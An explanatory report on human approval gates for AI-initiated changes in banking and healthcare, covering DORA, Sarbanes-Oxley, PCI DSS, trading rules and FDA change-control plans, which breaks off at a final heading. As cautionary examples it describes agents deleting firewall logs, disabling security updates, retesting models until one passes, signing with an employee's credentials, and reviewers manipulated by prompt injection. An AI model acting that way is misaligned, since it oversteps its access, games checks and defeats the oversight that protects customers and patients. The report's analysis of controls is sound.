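# Human approval of AI-initiated changes to critical systems in finance and healthcare

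## What an approval gate is and how one change passes through it

Banks, insurers, hospitals and medical device makers depend on software that they keep altering while people use it. A change is any alteration to the code, configuration, data structure, rules or access rights of a live system, meaning one that customers, staff or patients are relying on. A security patch to a payment service and a new fraud rule are both changes. An approval gate is a point in the change process that a change cannot pass until an authorised approver accepts it.

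AI systems now write many of these changes. Some, called agents, can also plan and take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. An agent given the goal of keeping a server running, for example, may read the server's logs, edit its settings and restart it. An AI-initiated change is one that an AI system wrote, proposed or carried out, even if a person took the final step. After examining a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, the Australian financial regulator APRA (2026) reported that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining the firms' controls on changes and releases.

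### Why changes matter for reliability

A working system usually keeps working until something in or around it changes. For banks, the most direct recent evidence comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026). The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked supervisors which root causes they saw most often behind non-malicious technology incidents between 2022 and 2024. Eight of 12 jurisdictions named "change control gaps", meaning that someone altered a system or its settings without proper authorisation, review and rigour. Seven named gaps in design, development and testing. These counts show how widespread each problem is across jurisdictions, not what share of outages it causes.

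Survey figures in the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) come closer to showing what share of outages changes cause. Among data-centre operators that had suffered major network outages in the past three years, 41% named configuration or change management failure as one of the most common causes, more than named any other cause. For major outages of IT systems and software, the figure was 51%, just behind faults in the software itself at 53%. Respondents could pick up to three causes, and the samples were small (122 and 74). Electrical power is still the main reason that data centres themselves go down. It is fair to call changes a leading cause of outages, though they don't rank first for every kind.

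European data do not show how often changes cause major technology incidents. Financial firms in the EU report such incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (called EU DORA here because a software research programme has the same initials). The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 of them. Firms could select more than one cause, and they attributed half of the incidents to system failure or malfunction, 19% to process failure and 12% to human error. None of the five available categories is "change", so a faulty update could be recorded under any of those three.

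The number of changes makes the problem harder. At an industry event held by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, one bank said it had made over 5 million changes in 2025 while significantly reducing its failure rate. No committee could read nearly 14,000 changes a day before they were made. Yet if only one in 10,000 went wrong, the bank would still have over 500 failures a year.

### Sorting changes and limiting the damage

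Organisations therefore sort changes by how much scrutiny they need. A standard change is a routine change of a type the organisation has approved in advance. Atlassian, which sells software for managing changes, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. A normal change needs its own approval, whether it is as large as moving a bank's systems to a new data centre or as small as a minor correction to the code that calculates interest. An emergency change follows a shortened route because waiting would do harm, for example when attackers are already using a security hole.

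A change advisory board is a committee that reviews proposed changes before release. It might ask whether a data-centre move clashes with the end of the tax year. ITIL 4, a widely used framework for running IT services, encourages organisations to spread authorisation more widely, through peer review or automated tests, and to use the board for expert advice on high-impact changes, according to Metro State's university IT guide *Change Enablement*.

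Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or makes a change may not approve it. An engineer who tells an agent to write a fix and then approves the result breaks this rule because she requested the change, even though she typed none of the code.

Some precautions take effect after approval. In a staged release, the organisation applies a change to a small part of the system first and extends it only if measurements stay normal. For example, a bank might give a new version of its app to 1% of customers on the first day. This limits the blast radius, the number of systems, customers or patients a faulty change can affect before someone stops it. Rollback means returning a system to its state before a change, for example by reinstalling last week's version of the app. In 13 of 15 jurisdictions, supervisors told the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision that banks require documented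 rollback plans and testing for all changes or at least the riskier ones. But the committee also describes a system migration in which the planned rollback failed and prolonged the outage.

### How much the AI does, and where the person stands

AI involvement in a change comes in three degrees, and the difference between them matters more than how capable the model is.

- **The AI drafts and a person submits.** An engineer asks a coding assistant for a fix, reads it, and files it under her own name. A colleague then reviews it as he would any other change. The main danger is that the engineer submits code she has not understood, while the colleague assumes that she has.
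- **The AI submits and a person approves.** The agent files the request itself. The approver may then be the first human being to look at the change at all.
- **The AI carries out the change and a person is told.** Nobody accepts the individual change beforehand. A message afterwards lets someone undo it, but a notification is not an approval gate.

The usual terms for oversight do not match these degrees one to one. Human in the loop means that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. Human in command means that people set and oversee the limits of a system's autonomy but do not approve each action. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, uses both terms in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It suggests human in the loop where accuracy matters more than speed,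 and human in command for highly autonomous AI, such as agents.

An approval gate on every change puts a human in the loop. If an agent makes changes without asking each time, a human can still be in command, provided that people have approved limits on those changes in advance. For example, a bank might let an agent add up to 20% more server capacity to a busy service but never touch the service's code. Without such limits, telling a person about a change afterwards is neither form of oversight. One agent can also work under both arrangements, adding capacity within its limit without asking and stopping for approval before changing code.

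Opinions differ on how far to rely on a human in the loop. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members drawn largely from banks and technology companies noted in February that keeping a person in the loop may become increasingly difficult as firms adopt agents. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, as well as its outputs. Cyber security agencies are more cautious. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do.

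Read strictly, the six agencies' advice would keep agents away from a bank's payment service altogether. On a looser reading, an agent that has no access to the live service, and whose work takes effect only after a person accepts it, is doing a lower-risk task than one that can change the service directly. This looser reading depends heavily on the approval gate working.

### One change from start to finish

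Suppose a bank's payment service treats a payment as failed when the receiving bank is slow to confirm it, and sends the money again. The bank allows its AI agent to submit changes but not to carry them out.

The agent first reads the service's logs and finds pairs of identical payments a few seconds apart. Even at this stage, it could mistake a symptom for the cause or pursue its goal in a way that nobody wanted. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

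Next the agent writes a fix that makes the service give each payment a reference and refuse to send the same reference twice. The design is sensible, but the agent builds the reference from the payer, the payee, the amount and the date. If a customer deliberately sends a friend £20 twice in one day, the second payment never arrives. An agent can also change more than the job requires. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. Because the agent has broad write access, it applies the patch and deletes the logs.

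The agent then tests the fix on a copy of the payment service that handles no real money. Every test passes, because the agent wrote the tests from the same understanding of the problem that produced the flaw, and the test data include no customer who pays the same person the same amount twice in a day. Human developers have this trouble too. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that banks struggle to make test systems match live ones because of masked data, links to outside systems, and differences in configuration and security controls.

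After the tests are complete, the agent files a change request containing a description of the change, the reason for it, the test results, an estimate of the blast radius and a rollback plan. If the agent files the fix as a standard change and nothing checks that label, the fix goes through without anyone reading it. The summary is also a weak point because the agent wrote it. "Prevents duplicate payments" is true but leaves out the part that matters. The bank also needs to know which agent filed the request and with what access rights, but APRA found that firms' identity and access systems have not yet adjusted to AI agents.

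Human review begins when the request goes to a named engineer on the payments team, who neither set the agent its task nor worked on the fix. She can accept it, reject it or send it back with questions. She will probably find the flaw if she reads the code and asks how the service builds the reference, but she will probably approve the change if she only reads the summary and looks at a page of passed tests. The Financial Stability Board says meaningful oversight needs people with sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unmodified. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful changes that reviewers stop, is the clearest measure of whether this step is worth having. Her approval also offers little protection unless the bank's systems ensure that the version she accepted is the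 version that runs.

If she approves, the bank's release software applies the fix to 1% of payments while an engineer on duty watches the measurements. Duplicate payments fall to zero, which looks like success. The missing payments show up only if the bank also compares what customers asked it to send with what it sent. The engineer can then stop the release at 1%. Otherwise, the software widens the release to 10% and then to all payments, and the bank learns of the flaw from its customers.

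The engineer on duty then orders a rollback. This restores the old code within minutes, but the duplicate payments resume. The rollback does not send the payments that the faulty version held back, so staff have to find and send them separately. Sometimes a bank cannot return to the earlier state. Banks at the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's event described "rolling forward" in such cases, which means keeping the new version running and repairing it with further changes.

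Throughout the process, the bank records the agent's identity, the request, the exact code, the test results, the engineer's name and the time of her decision, each stage of the release, and the rollback. Staff later use this record to work out why the tests and the review both missed the flaw. The record is reliable only if the identities in it are correct. If the agent had worked through an employee's account, the log would show an ordinary change by a trusted colleague. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related danger, in which an attacker acts through a trusted agent and detection is delayed because the resulting logs look legitimate.

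### Healthcare counterparts, and why one change is not one decision

Changes in hospitals go through the same steps, but different experts approve them. A clinical alert threshold is the value at which a monitoring or records system warns staff about a patient. An agent might notice that nurses dismiss most warnings of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and propose a higher threshold. This would reduce false alarms, but staff might take longer to notice some patients who are getting worse. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate, relies on a drug library, a stored list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. If a misplaced decimal point raises one limit tenfold, every pump that receives the new library may allow a dose it should block. A software engineer could miss the danger in either change, so the approver needs clinical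 knowledge.

Healthcare also has a form of advance approval, called a predetermined change control plan. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan together with a medical device, and the maker may later make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

Approving a change to a system differs from approving one loan or one diagnosis. The Financial Stability Board's example of a human in the loop is the approval of a health insurance claim. The reviewer has one file about one person, who is likely to notice a wrong refusal and may be able to appeal. A change to the rule that scores claims applies to every claim that follows. Its reviewer has to predict how the rule will behave in cases she has not seen, and people it treats wrongly may have no way of knowing that the rule changed. In other respects she is better placed than someone reviewing a single decision, because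 she can ask for tests on past claims, insist on a staged release and order a rollback.

Oversight of individual decisions therefore does not replace oversight of changes. A bank could require a loan officer to sign every loan and still let an agent make unapproved changes to the credit score that all those officers rely on.

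## What financial rules require before a system is changed

Financial rules on system changes have four main purposes. The first is to prevent fraud by insiders, since a programmer who can alter a payment system without anyone else's agreement could have it send him money. The second is to prevent outages, since a review may catch a fault before it affects customers. The third is to make someone accountable, because the firm can name the person who approved the change and could have refused it. The fourth is to leave evidence, so that an auditor can check a year later that the firm followed its own process.

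When people wrote every change, one signature from a competent colleague could serve all four purposes. When AI agents write changes, those purposes can require different checks. An automated test might prevent more outages than an engineer reviewing her fortieth change of the day, but only the engineer can be disciplined or asked to justify the approval. The binding rules described here do not mention AI-initiated changes, so how they apply depends on their exact wording and purpose.

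### EU DORA and Article 17

The broadest duty comes from EU DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to ensure that all changes to their technology are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". It also requires "appropriate lines of management" to approve the change process itself, but it does not specify who must approve each change.

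Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". It has no exemption for small changes, which according to the preamble carry risk "regardless of their scale". Article 1 allows firms to fit their procedures to their size and risk, so a small insurer does not need the same procedures as a global bank. Article 17's requirements are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the change.

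The article lists eight elements, (a) to (h), that a firm's change procedures must contain. The bank described earlier, whose agent wrote a fix for duplicate payments that also blocked genuine repeat payments, is an example of how these elements apply in practice.

Element (a) is a check that the change meets the firm's security requirements. Element (b), on independent approval, matters most for agents and is discussed below. Element (c) requires the firm to assign clear roles and responsibilities for planning the change, designing the transition, controlled testing and quality assurance. In the example, the agent tested its own fix. A separate tester might have caught the flaw, but Article 17 requires only the approvers to be independent.

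Element (d) covers documenting and communicating the change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes. The agent's summary, "prevents duplicate payments", would arguably satisfy this. A measurable outcome, such as "every payment a customer orders goes out exactly once", would have given the approver something to check the fix against.

Under element (e), the firm must have fall-back procedures and say who is responsible for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one. Elements (f) and (g) deal with emergency changes, which a firm may approve after making them. Element (h) requires the firm to identify how a change could affect existing security measures and whether it needs new ones. An agent that deleted firewall logs while installing a patch would risk breaching element (h).

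Article 17 also requires central counterparties and central securities depositories to test their systems under simulated stress after a significant change. Whole markets depend on these institutions. Central counterparties stand between the buyer and the seller of a trade, and central securities depositories keep records of who owns securities.

Much of the evidence comes from requirements in neighbouring articles. Firms must log events related to change management and protect the logs from tampering (Article 12). They must give people and systems unique identities (Article 20) and keep users identifiable for their actions at all times (Article 21). When an agent works through an employee's account, it is harder to tell which of them took an action.

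Article 16 requires firms to test and approve systems before use and after maintenance. It also requires source code reviews that include both static testing, in which a tool analyses the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs the code. These duties also apply, according to risk, to systems built by staff outside the technology department, such as a pricing tool that an actuary has an AI assistant write. Testing is made harder by a rule that test systems may hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised copies of live data, except during approved periods of limited length. Such privacy rules help to explain why test systems use masked data, which the Basel Committee found keeps them from matching live ones.

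### How independent the approver must be

Element (b) of Article 17 requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those "responsible for requesting and implementing" them. According to the preamble, this separation is meant to ensure objectivity and prevent conflicts of interest. It makes fraud harder because a dishonest insider needs an accomplice. It also helps prevent outages, because an approver who is new to the change is less likely to share its author's assumptions.

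Element (b) allows the same party to request and implement a change, but a party that does either may not also approve it. An agent may therefore notice a fault, request a fix, write it and install it, provided that another party approves it. An engineer who approves work that she asked an agent to do would breach the rule.

It is less clear how independent the approver must be. A colleague on the same payments team could not approve the fix if "functions" means departments, but he could if it means roles that people take for a particular change. The second reading fits better with Article 1's allowance for a firm's size, and many software teams already work this way. A firm that relies on it should still be able to show that the colleague is free to refuse. For instance, he shouldn't report to the person who requested the change or earn a bonus for releasing it on time.

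Writing for Malta's financial regulator in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Aquilina (2026) says the regulator encourages firms to have different people approve and implement material changes, such as replacing a core platform. He does not say whether the approver can be on the implementer's team. For certain small firms under a simplified regime, Article 38 of the Commission's regulation repeats EU DORA's list from "recorded" to "verified" but has no equivalent of element (b), the requirement for independent approval. A firm with three technologists may struggle to find an approver who had no part in the change.

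### Sarbanes-Oxley and the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. Section 404 does not mention software, but companies use software to produce their accounts, so anyone who can change that software without being detected can also change the accounts.

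Auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under it, a company's internal control is not effective if it has even one material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a large misstatement going uncaught. Such a weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor may therefore report one if developers could release code to the ledger without approval, even if nobody ever did. Auditors must also look at controls against override by management. An approval requirement that applies to every engineer could still fail if a senior executive can quietly disable it.

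Change control also saves auditors work. An automated control, such as a program that matches invoices to orders, behaves the same way until someone alters it. Auditors may rely on an earlier test of such a control if they confirm that it has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes are effective. If an AI agent can alter the program freely, auditors can no longer rely on the earlier test. To test the change controls, auditors typically sample changes from the system's records and ask for proof that someone other than the developer approved each one before release.

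Most US public companies judge their controls against a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), written for COSO, applies that framework to AI that generates text, images or code. It advises firms to treat the AI's outputs as claims that need validation, and to name an owner for each AI tool who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. It also classes an AI system's prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as configuration, to be managed as rigorously as other controlled settings. On this view, rewording the instructions of an agent that posts journal entries is a change to the accounting system. The guidance is voluntary and does not replace ordinary change management or separation of duties.

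### Payment cards

PCI DSS is a security standard that card networks impose by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4, a business changing a live system must record the reason for the change and its effect on security, obtain "documented change approval by authorized parties", test the change, and have a way to return to a secure state if it fails. Under requirement 6.5.4, the business must also separate roles between live systems and those used for development and testing, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

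An "authorized party" most naturally means a person or a committee. The non-binding guidance printed beside the requirement refers to individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. The standard leaves more room for automation in the review of custom code, which businesses must carry out before release, either manually or with automated tools. If the review is manual, someone other than the code's author must do it, and management must approve the result. Allowing automated review of code does not go as far as allowing automated approval of a release.

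The word "author" creates a loophole. If an agent wrote the code, the engineer who set its task is not literally the author and could claim to be an independent reviewer. As an example of human–AI collaboration, Emett and colleagues describe a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it. Her review is useful, but a dishonest programmer could approve whatever she had asked the AI to write. Article 17 avoids this problem by separating approvers from both requesters and implementers.

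### Trading algorithms

A faulty trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a trader notices. The rules for algorithmic trading are more specific about who approves changes. Under EU RTS 6, a 2017 regulation that binds investment firms that trade by algorithm, only "a person designated by senior management" may authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment, and the depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change.

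Before release, the firm must test the algorithm away from live markets, including under stressed conditions. The firm must also set limits on the instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the venues it uses. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An AI reviewer could prepare the file for the designated person but could not take that person's place.

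SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to US broker-dealers that have direct access to a market or give it to customers. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and orders that look erroneous. These controls must be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule limits the damage a bad change to an algorithm can do and makes a named executive accountable for the limits, but it doesn't require a person to approve each change. A firm has good reason to require a person's approval before an AI agent raises the thresholds, even if it lets the agent adjust the algorithm itself, because the thresholds are part of the controls the chief executive certifies.

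### What US supervisors have said about agents

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, to replace guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

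The guidance's boundaries can look odd. If an agent retunes a bank's fraud system, the guidance covers the statistical score that estimates how suspicious a payment looks, because that score is a model. It excludes a fixed rule that blocks transfers above $10,000 to new payees, because no statistical theory underlies the rule. It also excludes the agent that changes both.

Under the same footnote, banks should let their general risk management and governance practices guide the controls for agents, even though agents are out of scope. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, takes this to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. It also noted that the agencies were planning to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

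Even for ordinary models, SR 26-2 is not enforceable, though supervisors can act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. Its most useful idea for approval gates is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. An engineer who may comment on an agent's change but cannot stop it does not meet that description.

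FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI, *GenAI*, to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The section lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks. It suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. These suggestions are not binding, but FINRA's older rules are, and they apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business.

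Elsewhere in the report, FINRA criticises firms for setting the thresholds of their market-abuse surveillance too high or too low to identify meaningful activity, and for failing to re-evaluate them as the business changes. A firm whose agent tunes those thresholds would have to defend them just as if an analyst had chosen them. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post that creates no new requirements, reports that firms are beginning to explore agents for writing and testing software, managing infrastructure, detecting fraud and executing trades.

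### Whether approval has to come from a human

EU RTS 6 requires a person. Under the other rules the question is open, because none of them defines approval.

The argument for accepting an automated check rests partly on the wording of Article 17, which refers to "functions" and "mechanisms". In the same regulation's article on identities, the European Commission wrote "natural persons and systems", so its drafters distinguished human beings from machines when it mattered to them. The argument also draws on existing practice, in which a program that confirms that a request is a standard change is applying a decision that people have already made.

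An independent check can also serve the purposes of approval. Bribery and persuasion don't affect a security test, and the test records its own result. Emett and colleagues also see a role for AI in such checks, and suggest comparing outputs across independent models as part of monitoring and validation that would otherwise be impractical at scale.

Those who think approval needs a person can also point to the text. EU DORA lists "tested", "assessed" and "approved" separately. The word "approved" would be redundant if passing a test were enough, so it presumably means a decision to accept the remaining risk. COSO defines internal control as a process "effected by" a company's board, management and other personnel, which doesn't include software (definition reproduced in CAQ's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2019). UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo research centre,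 wrote that human reviewers "are the control" in its commentary on COSO's new guidance.

The more fundamental argument for human approval is accountability. A bank can retrain or dismiss an engineer who approves a change carelessly, and a regulator can question her. She knows this when she decides, so she has a personal stake in the decision that a program lacks, even though the bank can correct the program if it is faulty.

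This is a good reason to have a person answerable for every change, but it does not mean that a person must read every change. A manager who approves an automated check, sets its limits and answers for what it misses is also accountable. People can "effect" a control by designing and running it, as they do with the automated controls that auditors already test. Even UWCISA describes a range of review, from redoing the AI's work in high-risk cases to checking a sample in low-risk ones, which leaves most of the low-risk outputs unreviewed.

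Whether an automated check counts as approval depends on what it decides. Outside EU RTS 6, there is a good case for counting a fixed check that enforces limits people approved in advance. Under the 20% limit on extra server capacity, for example, a program can confirm that a request for 15% is allowed. The case is much weaker for an AI model that judges whether an unforeseen change is acceptable, because no person has accepted the risk of that change, individually or as a type, and the model's owner cannot say in advance what it will let through. If a bank relied on such a model alone to approve changes to its payment service, its compliance would depend on how a supervisor interprets the word "approved", and FINRA's list of risks suggests that supervisors lean against accepting the model's judgement alone.

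### When one engineer directs both agents

Suppose an engineer has one agent write a payment fix and a second agent review it, and the bank's release software accepts the second agent's verdict as the approval. The log shows two identities, but the engineer can rewrite the reviewer's instructions, substitute a more lenient model or repeat the review until it passes. A dishonest engineer could therefore put a harmful change into the payment service on her own, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

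The arrangement fails Article 17 because the function that requested the change controls its approval. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 21, which requires firms to prevent combinations of access rights that someone could use to bypass controls. Authority over both agents is effectively such a combination.

Even if the engineer is honest, both agents work from her account of the task, so neither may think of a case that she has overlooked. If they run on the same model, they may also share its blind spots. Auditors must assess other people's competence and objectivity before using their work, and the PCAOB bars them from using the work of people with little objectivity, however competent. The rule is about people, but the same reasoning applies to AI reviewers, since a more capable model reviews better but is no more independent of the engineer who directs it.

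A bank can fix much of this by giving the reviewing agent to another team. That team would own the agent's instructions, run it under a separate identity and require approval for any change to it. The engineer could then neither adjust the reviewer nor overrule it. Using a different model would reduce shared errors. The code under review may still contain text that manipulates the reviewing agent, an attack called prompt injection, which Emett and colleagues include among the risks of generative AI.

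An arrangement serves the anti-fraud purpose of separation of duties if no one person, even with all the agents she controls, could get a harmful change into the live system. This practical test does not settle whether the reviewing agent's verdict counts as approval. For a payment service, it is safer to have a second person decide, using the agent's review as part of the evidence.

The table sets the rules side by side. The last two rows are guidance.

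| Rule | Whom it binds | What needs approval | Who approves | Evidence the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU DORA, Article 9, and Article 17 of Regulation 2024/1774 | Most EU financial firms | Every change to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters; also the change process | A function independent of those that request and implement the change; management for the process | Purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcomes; protected logs of change events |
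| Article 38 of the same regulation | Certain small EU financial firms | Every change to technology systems | Not specified | A record of each change |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | US public companies | No list; in practice, changes to systems that affect the accounts | Not specified; auditors look for someone other than the developer | Proof of approval before release, for auditors to sample |
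| PCI DSS 4, requirement 6.5 | Businesses that handle card data, by contract | Changes to live systems | "Authorized parties" | Reason, security impact, approval and test results |
| EU RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Deployment or substantial update of an algorithm; material changes to live trading systems | A person designated by senior management | Date and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it |
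| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US broker-dealers with market access | Risk controls on orders, not each change to an algorithm | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Written controls, regular reviews and the annual certificate |
| SR 26-2 | No one; most relevant to US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Nothing for agents, which are out of scope; validation for ordinary models | Independent experts challenge ordinary models | Model inventory and documentation |
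| FINRA on agents | No one; existing rules still bind member firms | Firms consider where to have a human in the loop | Firms decide | Firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions |

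## What healthcare rules require before a system is changed

Regulators have written detailed rules for changes that manufacturers make to medical devices containing AI, such as retraining software that reads X-rays. But when an AI agent changes some other system, such as a hospital's patient records or the controls in a drug factory, hospitals and drug makers mostly have to rely on older rules written for changes made by people.

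The confusion matters because permission for one kind of change does not cover the other. A device maker's authorised plan for retraining its X-ray software does not permit a hospital to let an agent edit the hospital's records system. The two cases overlap if the device maker uses an agent to do the retraining, and the maker must then meet the same requirements as if its engineers had done the work.

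### Predetermined change control plans

A US manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before changing an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for software that improves with each round of new data. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so the manufacturer needs no new submission when it makes them.

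The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. The current version is the August 2025 reissue. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, its device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

A plan begins with a **description of modifications**. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For each change, the maker gives the reason and the expected frequency. It also states whether every hospital will get the same version and whether installation will be automatic or involve a person. Suitable changes include higher accuracy after retraining, compatibility with more scanners, and better performance for a group of patients who previously had little data available.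 Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will carry out each change, from collecting data to releasing the new version. The maker must keep its test data away from the people and programs that train the model, and should generally take those data from different hospitals. It sets the pass marks in advance, then compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing only with the previous version could hide a slow decline, since five updates that each lose one percentage point of accuracy would lose five in total.

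If a new version fails, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This rule is especially useful when an agent does the work, because it could otherwise retrain and retest a model hundreds of times until one version passes by luck.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another. For example, retraining a model and adding a new scanner may each be safe on its own, but the retrained model may do badly on the new scanner's images.

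When the maker later wants to make a change, it checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If so, it documents and releases the change. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules determine whether the maker must submit it to the FDA. If the plan lists the change but the maker could not follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

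Few makers have used this route so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but did not identify the reasons for it. Some makers may not intend to retrain their devices. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), covers plans for devices more generally.

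A plan sets pre-approved limits on changes, and the FDA does not rule out updates that software installs without a person's involvement. It says it will consider such updates case by case, and that boundaries on their range may help its review. The maker and the regulator keep overall control of these updates but do not approve each one.

### Retraining an X-ray reader

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. A feeding tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill a patient. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and extend the software to new X-ray machines.

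The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software finds 90% of misplaced tubes. The plan might say that the maker can release a retrained version only if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate (a range that allows for luck in the choice of test images) lies entirely above 90% and false alarms rise by no more than two percentage points.

The maker retrains the model and tests it on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version finds 570 of 600 misplaced tubes, its detection rate is 95%, with an interval of about 93% to 97%, and it passes because the whole interval is above 90%. If it found 57 of only 60, the rate would still be 95%, but the interval would extend below 90% and the version would fail. The maker also checks the false alarms and whether the new version does worse for any group of patients. If the results are good, the maker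 updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without a new submission.

Suppose the protocol says that two radiologists must agree on where each tube ends, and the maker uses only one because it is short of staff. The accuracy figures may look just as good, but the maker has not followed its protocol. In a similar FDA example, a maker of ventilator software has to establish the right answer by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission even though its plan lists the change.

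In another FDA example, a maker uses the same images to train the software to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan does not mention the new function. The maker needs a new submission because the FDA has never reviewed the risks of using the software for that purpose.

### Changes to devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the US plan. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices that carry more than minimal risk. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any later change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For many others, the maker must tell the notified body if it plans substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

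The phrase "significant change" has a narrower meaning. Some older devices can temporarily stay on sale under certificates from before the regulation, but they lose this permission if the maker significantly changes their design or intended purpose. A maker may therefore choose not to retrain an old device.

The EU AI Act will add a provision closer to the US plan. Under Article 43, a change to an AI system that keeps learning after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider, usually the manufacturer, specified it in advance and it formed part of the original assessment.

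### Quality systems and signatures

A manufacturer with a plan authorised by the FDA must still follow its own change control. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to determine how significant a design change is, then review, verify, validate where appropriate, and approve the change before implementing it. The review must consider devices that customers already have.

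These duties apply to small software fixes as well as to retraining, whether an engineer or an agent wrote the code. The clause does not specify who must approve a change. The FDA's previous regulation required each design review to include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. ISO 13485 is less explicit, and neither requires as much separation of duties as EU finance rules do. A device maker that wants an independent approver for its agents' work should write that into its own procedures.

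ISO 13485 also applies to the agent as a tool. Clause 4.1.6 requires a maker to validate software used in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. If an agent writes the test reports that approvals depend on, the maker has to show that the agent is fit for that job. The maker should consider revalidating the agent when the agent's supplier switches to a new model.

The US rule that comes closest to requiring a human approver is 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records and signatures that companies keep under FDA rules. It does not itself require anyone to approve a change, but where another FDA rule requires a signature, an electronic one must belong to a single person whose identity the company has verified. The signed record must show the person's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as "approval" or "authorship". An AI agent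 cannot supply such a signature, and one that signed with an employee's credentials would falsify the record. Part 11 also requires time-stamped audit trails in which later entries do not obscure earlier ones.

### Hospital systems in the US and England

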